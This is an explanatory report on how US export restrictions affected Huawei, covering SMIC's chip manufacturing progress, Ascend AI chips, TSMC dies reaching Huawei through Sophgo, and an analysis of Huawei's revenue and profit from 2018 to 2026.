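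High-end Kirin chips nevertheless returned in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with the Kirin 9000S processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found that SMIC had made it with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers indicate newer generations of manufacturing technology, which fit more transistors into the same area. TSMC had made a 7-nanometre Kirin for Huawei in 2018 and a 5-nanometre one in 2020. Huawei could again get advanced phone processors, but they were made with an older generation of technology than the one it had lost.

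SMIC has improved since then. Some of the Mate 80 phones that Huawei launched in November 2025 use a processor called the Kirin 9030. TechInsights found that SMIC had made this chip with a newer process, N+3, which packs transistors more densely than its 7-nanometre process but less densely than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. At the end of 2025, when TSMC was starting volume production at 2 nanometres, SMIC had therefore still not quite matched the process TSMC used for Huawei in 2020. By this comparison, SMIC is more than five years behind TSMC in manufacturing.

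SMIC's main obstacle is that it cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines TSMC uses to print the finest layers of its advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to export them to China. SMIC has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes, which takes longer and usually leaves more defective chips. Even without the Huawei rules, SMIC would lack the newer machines, but Huawei could still go to TSMC.

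### Ascend and AI computing

TSMC also made the first Ascend processors, which Huawei designed to train and run AI models, but Huawei later moved their production to SMIC. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says the newer Ascend 950 now handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. This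 compares two sites, not the companies' total capacity, but Epoch AI also finds that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones are less energy-efficient.

### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei through another customer

TSMC still made some of Huawei's AI chips after 2020. According to Reuters, as cited by TechSpot, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which ordered the chips from TSMC. On 11 October 2024, TSMC discovered that chips it had made for a customer had reached Huawei. It stopped shipments to that customer and told the American and Taiwanese authorities, a Taiwanese official said in Fortune (2024).

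Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reports that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. These were dies, the pieces of silicon that a manufacturer cuts from a wafer and packages. The Ascend 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so the supply would have been enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs if none were lost in packaging. Ascend sales from these years therefore overstate what SMIC could make. TechInsights still found TSMC dies in 910C processors that it examined in 2025.

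The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025, according to Verdict. In April 2025, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of that size would imply sales of at least $500 million. At the time, it was unclear how and when the case would end (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). As of December 2026, no penalty against TSMC appears to be public. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*).

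The Sophgo case exposed a weakness in the 2020 rules, which depend on what the seller knows about a chip's destination. Huawei could hide the destination by having another company place the order. In November 2026, BIS told foundries that they could no longer rely on a customer's own description of a chip's performance. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

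### Does the cutoff still limit Huawei?

The loss of TSMC arguably still limits Huawei. Its phone processors in late 2025 were made on a less advanced process than TSMC had used for them five years earlier, while its competitors could still order chips made on TSMC's latest. The Sophgo orders also suggest this, since Huawei would have had little reason to obtain millions of dies through another company if SMIC could have supplied enough of them.

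The other reading is that the cutoff sped up the growth of a Chinese supply chain. Before 2020, Huawei had little reason to give its best designs to SMIC. Afterwards, SMIC gained a customer with experienced chip designers, a large phone business and no better manufacturer available. The progress from the Mate 60 to the Mate 80 supports this, as does DeepSeek's use of the Ascend 950.

According to Gartner, China's share of world chip revenue fell only slightly in 2021, from 6.7 to 6.5 per cent, even though HiSilicon had lost most of its sales. That implies that the combined revenue of all other Chinese chip companies rose by roughly 60 per cent, more than twice as fast as the world market. But prices were unusually high that year, and many Chinese designers had their chips made abroad, so this growth is a poor measure of manufacturing in China.

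The evidence for the first reading is stronger because it comes from directly comparing the chips Huawei had with the chips it can get now. The second is plausible but harder to test, because China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2019 and SMIC would have tried to develop advanced processes without Huawei's orders. Huawei probably helped SMIC develop them sooner, but could not supply the extreme ultraviolet machines SMIC would need to catch up with TSMC.

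## Huawei's revenue before and after the restrictions

Huawei's revenue rose in 2019 and 2020, after the first listings, and fell by 28.6 per cent in 2021, its first full year without TSMC as a supplier. In 2025 revenue was still about 1.2 per cent below the 2020 peak. Huawei is not publicly traded, but it publishes annual accounts audited by KPMG.

| Year | Revenue (CNY billion) | Change on year | Net profit (CNY billion) |
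|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | +19.5% | 59.3 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | +19.1% | 62.7 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | +3.8% | 64.6 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | −28.6% | 113.7 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | +0.9% | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | +9.6% | 87.0 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | +22.4% | 62.6 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | +2.2% | 68.0 |
| First half of 2026 | 467.8 | +9.6% | 23.8 |

The figures up to 2021 are from Huawei's 2021 annual report. Revenue for 2022 to 2024 is from TelecomLead's *Huawei reports 22% revenue surge, with 71% of sales from China*, and the 2025 results are from Huawei (2026). The 2026 figures, from BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026), cover January to June.

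### Growth after the first listings

Huawei's revenue grew almost as fast in 2019 as it had in 2018, so the May 2019 listing did not cause an immediate collapse. TSMC was still supplying HiSilicon, and the temporary general license was in effect. The 2019 figure also includes four and a half months before the listing.

Huawei's revenue shifted towards China, which provided 52 per cent of the total in 2018, 59 per cent in 2019 and 67 per cent in 2020. Revenue from the rest of the world fell from about 352 billion yuan in 2019 to 293 billion in 2020, but sales in China rose by more than that decline. *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions*, by Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven, puts Huawei's share of the Chinese smartphone market at 44.1 per cent in 2020, up from 14.6 per cent in 2015.

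Huawei's revenue kept growing in 2019 and 2020, so the listing alone did not shrink the company, though it may still have harmed it. The listing may not be the only reason growth slowed in 2020, because the pandemic began that year and Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in September.

### The fall of 2021 by business

Huawei's revenue came from a consumer business (phones, tablets, computers and watches), a carrier business that builds telecoms networks, and an enterprise business that sells to other companies and governments.

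| Business | 2020 (CNY billion) | 2021 (CNY billion) | Change | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 482.9 | 243.4 | −49.6% | 94.1% |
| Carrier | 302.6 | 281.5 | −7.0% | 8.3% |
| Enterprise | 100.3 | 102.4 | +2.1% | −0.8% |
| Other | 5.5 | 9.5 | +72.3% | −1.6% |
| Total | 891.4 | 636.8 | −28.6% | 100% |

The consumer business lost 239.5 billion yuan of revenue, 94 per cent of the group's net fall of 254.6 billion.

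Phone shipments had started to fall a year earlier. The research firm IDC counted 240.6 million Huawei phones in 2019 and 189.0 million in 2020, including those sold under its Honor brand. Huawei dropped out of IDC's annual ranking of the five largest makers in 2021, so it must have shipped fewer phones than the fifth-placed company, which shipped about 128 million in 2021 and 99 million in 2022. Huawei's totals were probably far lower. Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak* cites a consultancy's estimate of more than 45 million phones in 2024, up by at least a quarter, which implies roughly 36 million in 2023.

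Revenue in China fell by 184.7 billion yuan, or 31 per cent, which accounted for 73 per cent of the total decline. Revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell by 27 per cent.

### The loss of Google's services

Android, the operating system on Huawei's phones, is open source, so Huawei could keep using the basic version after the listing. To include Google's own apps, such as the Play Store, Maps, YouTube and Gmail, a phone maker needs a contract with Google and certification of each model. Google could no longer provide the apps for Huawei models launched after May 2019, and buyers could not easily install the Play Store themselves. Older models kept the apps and continued to receive updates.

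Losing Google's services made little difference in China, where the government already blocked many of them. Abroad, it made Huawei's new phones much less attractive. Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues measured the effect with IDC's quarterly sales data for the United States and 26 European countries. They compared Huawei and Honor with Xiaomi and other Chinese brands over nine quarters before the listing and five after, up to June 2020.

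Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues estimate that the number of phones Huawei and Honor sold fell by 74.1 per cent relative to the other Chinese brands, and their prices by 19.5 per cent, though the price estimate is less certain. A shortage of parts would normally have raised prices. The fall in both sales and prices suggests that customers wanted the phones less, which fits the loss of Google's services better than a lack of chips.

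The 74 per cent measures Huawei's decline relative to the comparison group, not the fall in its actual sales. Some of the customers Huawei lost bought from brands in that group, which widens the gap between the two. Huawei and Honor sold 10.6 million phones in these markets in the second quarter of 2019 and 7.4 million a year later, a fall of 30 per cent. The average price fell from $337 to $216, so their revenue from phones there fell by about 55 per cent.

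The economists also modelled how buyers choose between phones, to isolate the effect of Google's services. They estimate that the average buyer would pay about $56 more for a phone with them. In the model, losing the services cuts unit sales by 25.6 per cent for Huawei and 35.5 per cent for Honor, and costs the two brands $1.29 billion in profit over five quarters. These effects are much smaller than those in the direct comparison. Damage to Huawei's reputation, which the main model leaves out, may explain part of the difference.

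This is good evidence that the 2019 listing hurt Huawei's phone sales in Europe, but it doesn't cover China, and the data end before TSMC's deliveries stopped. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) note in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that there is little evidence on how export controls affect the finances of the firms they target.

Huawei's revenue outside China fell by about 70 billion yuan in 2021, or 27 per cent of the total decline. This is a rough upper limit on the effect of losing Google's services that year, because it also includes lost sales of network equipment and of phones that Huawei could not make for lack of chips. Losing Google had already reduced sales in 2019 and 2020, so its full cost to Huawei was larger than its share of the 2021 decline.

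### Chips, Honor and 5G building

Chinese carriers had built much of their first round of 5G networks by the end of 2020 and needed less new equipment in 2021. Huawei's carrier revenue fell by 21.2 billion yuan worldwide that year, so lower demand from Chinese carriers can account for at most about 8 per cent of the group's decline. The true share is probably smaller, because several European governments and operators had also excluded Huawei from their 5G networks.

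The chip shortage that followed the 2020 rules had a much larger effect. Huawei could buy 4G chips under licence, but the Mate 50 and Nova 10 phones of 2022 and the P60 of 2023 all lacked 5G, which competitors widely offered by then. The disruption also appears in Huawei's accounts, which show an inventory write-down of 11.3 billion yuan in 2020, compared with 1.4 billion in 2021. Huawei said that the restrictions might prevent it from using some of its materials and goods.

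In November 2020, Huawei agreed to sell Honor to Shenzhen Zhixin New Information Technology. The sale freed Honor from the restrictions, and some of its phones had Google's services again from 2021. It also removed Honor's revenue from Huawei's accounts, although much of the business continued under the new owner.

Huawei does not publish Honor's revenue. In the model by Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues, Honor provides about 18 per cent of Huawei and Honor's combined phone revenue in Europe and the United States without sanctions. If the same share applied to the whole consumer business in 2020, Honor would have brought in about 88 billion yuan, or 35 per cent of the group's revenue decline in 2021. This is only an illustration, because Honor's share in China may have been quite different and the consumer business sells much more than phones.

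The chip shortage and the Honor sale together probably explain at least two-thirds of the fall in revenue. Even if the entire carrier decline had happened in China, Huawei's other revenue there would still have fallen by 163 billion yuan, or 64 per cent of the total decline, and neither 5G construction nor the loss of Google services can account for that. The chip shortage also affected phone sales abroad. But the two causes cannot be separated. Huawei sold Honor because the brand could not get parts while Huawei owned it, so treating the sale as an independent cause would understate the effect of the restrictions.

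Huawei reported that the 2019 and 2020 listings and the August 2020 rule "adversely affected" supplies and sales, but it gave no amount, so its accounts do not show how much each US measure reduced revenue. The timing and size of the fall in China suggest that the 2020 rules were the main cause. The 2019 listing contributed by cutting off Google's services, and probably also through its effect on Honor, which lost those services before it lost its chip supply.

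### Why profit rose in the same year

Net profit rose by 76 per cent in 2021, from 64.6 billion to 113.7 billion yuan, mainly because Huawei sold parts of its business. It recorded a gain of 57.4 billion yuan on that year's sales of Honor and xFusion, a server subsidiary, which was more than the entire increase in net profit. Without gains on disposals in either year, operating profit would have fallen by about 11 per cent, from 71.9 billion to 64.0 billion yuan.

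That is still a small fall for a company that had lost more than a quarter of its revenue. Huawei's cost of sales fell by 42 per cent, faster than its revenue, so its gross margin rose from 36.7 to 48.3 per cent. The margin rose partly because the products Huawei still sold were more profitable on average, and partly because it wrote down less inventory. Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on research and development, slightly more than in 2020.

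The buyers of Honor and xFusion were to pay in instalments, and the final price was uncertain, so the sales could still affect profit in later years. An unnamed Huawei insider said in Yicai's *Huawei's Profit Falls 28% to USD8.6 Billion in 2024* that the 2024 accounts gave a truer picture because they no longer included income from divested units. Huawei's profit from 2021 to 2023 is therefore a poor measure of how well it coped with the restrictions.

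### The recovery to 2025

Revenue barely grew in 2022 and did not recover strongly until 2024, the first full year after Huawei-designed 5G phone chips returned. Consumer revenue rose 38.3 per cent that year to 339.0 billion yuan, and this increase accounted for about 59 per cent of the group's revenue growth. According to Fidelity, the number of usable chips from each production run still limited Huawei's phone business.

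According to Zhang (2026), in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*, revenue growth slowed to 2.2 per cent in 2025, although revenue was the second-highest on record. It was almost back to its 2020 level, but less of it came from the consumer business. That business provided 54 per cent of revenue in 2020. By 2025 its share was 39.1 per cent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*, which implies consumer revenue of about 344 billion yuan, 29 per cent less than in 2020. All other revenue grew by about 31 per cent over the same period. These comparisons are approximate because Huawei has redrawn its business divisions since 2020.

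Car technology was Huawei's fastest-growing business. Its revenue from supplying software and components to carmakers rose 72 per cent in 2025, to 45 billion yuan. Its network equipment business also did well. *Backfire* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei's share of the world telecoms equipment market rose from 29 per cent in early 2018 to 31 per cent by 2024.

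Huawei did not recover in the same way abroad. China provided about 70 per cent of its revenue in 2025, up from 52 per cent in 2018. In Europe, where Huawei had sold 23.2 per cent of smartphones in 2019, its share was about 2.4 per cent in March 2025, according to Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues.

Huawei's revenue has probably now passed its 2020 peak. In the twelve months to June 2026 it was about 922 billion yuan, 3 per cent more than in 2020. Profit fell by 36 per cent in the first half of 2026, which BNN Bloomberg attributes to higher input costs and research spending. According to preliminary IDC data, Huawei's phone sales in China were still growing in the third quarter, even though the market as a whole shrank by 15.4 per cent (TechNode, *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter*, 2026).

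### How much revenue did Huawei lose?

Huawei would probably have grown without the restrictions, so it may have lost revenue in the long term even if its annual revenue returned to the 2020 level. Any estimate of the loss depends on how fast Huawei is assumed to have grown without them.

The table compares Huawei's actual revenue with projections under four growth assumptions. The first is no growth after 2020, which is close to the record of Ericsson, its Swedish rival in network equipment. Ericsson's sales were about 232 billion kronor in 2020 and, judging by its research spending, about the same in 2025. The second continues Huawei's 2020 growth rate. The third uses the growth of Xiaomi, its Chinese rival in phones, whose revenue rose from 245.9 billion yuan in 2020 to 457.3 billion in 2025. The fourth continues Huawei's 19.5 per cent growth of 2018, the year before the listing.

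| Assumed growth | Revenue in 2021 (CNY billion) | Shortfall in 2021 | Revenue in 2025 (CNY billion) | Shortfall in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after 2020 | 891 | 255 | 891 | 10 |
| 3.8% a year after 2020 | 925 | 288 | 1,074 | 193 |
| Xiaomi's growth after 2020 | 1,190 | 553 | 1,658 | 777 |
| 19.5% a year after 2018 | 1,231 | 594 | 2,510 | 1,629 |

The highest estimate of Huawei's lost revenue is a little over twice the lowest for 2021, but more than 150 times the lowest for 2025, because small differences in the assumed growth rate add up over the years. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Huawei lost at least 250 billion yuan of revenue in 2021, provided that figure includes Honor and the small effect of 5G building. A single figure for 2025 would depend more on the chosen growth rate than on the effect of the restrictions.

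The two higher estimates for 2025 are almost certainly too high. Few companies of Huawei's size keep growing by nearly 20 per cent a year, and at that rate its revenue would have reached about $359 billion in 2025. Xiaomi gained customers from Huawei's decline and has since started selling cars, so Huawei could not have expected the same growth without the restrictions. Zero growth is probably too low, since Huawei sold phones as well as network equipment and its phone business had been growing quickly. The second assumption is more cautious, but it starts from a year in which the listing had already reduced Huawei's sales abroad. It is plausible that the restrictions lowered Huawei's 2025 revenue by a few hundred billion yuan, but a more precise estimate is not possible from its accounts.
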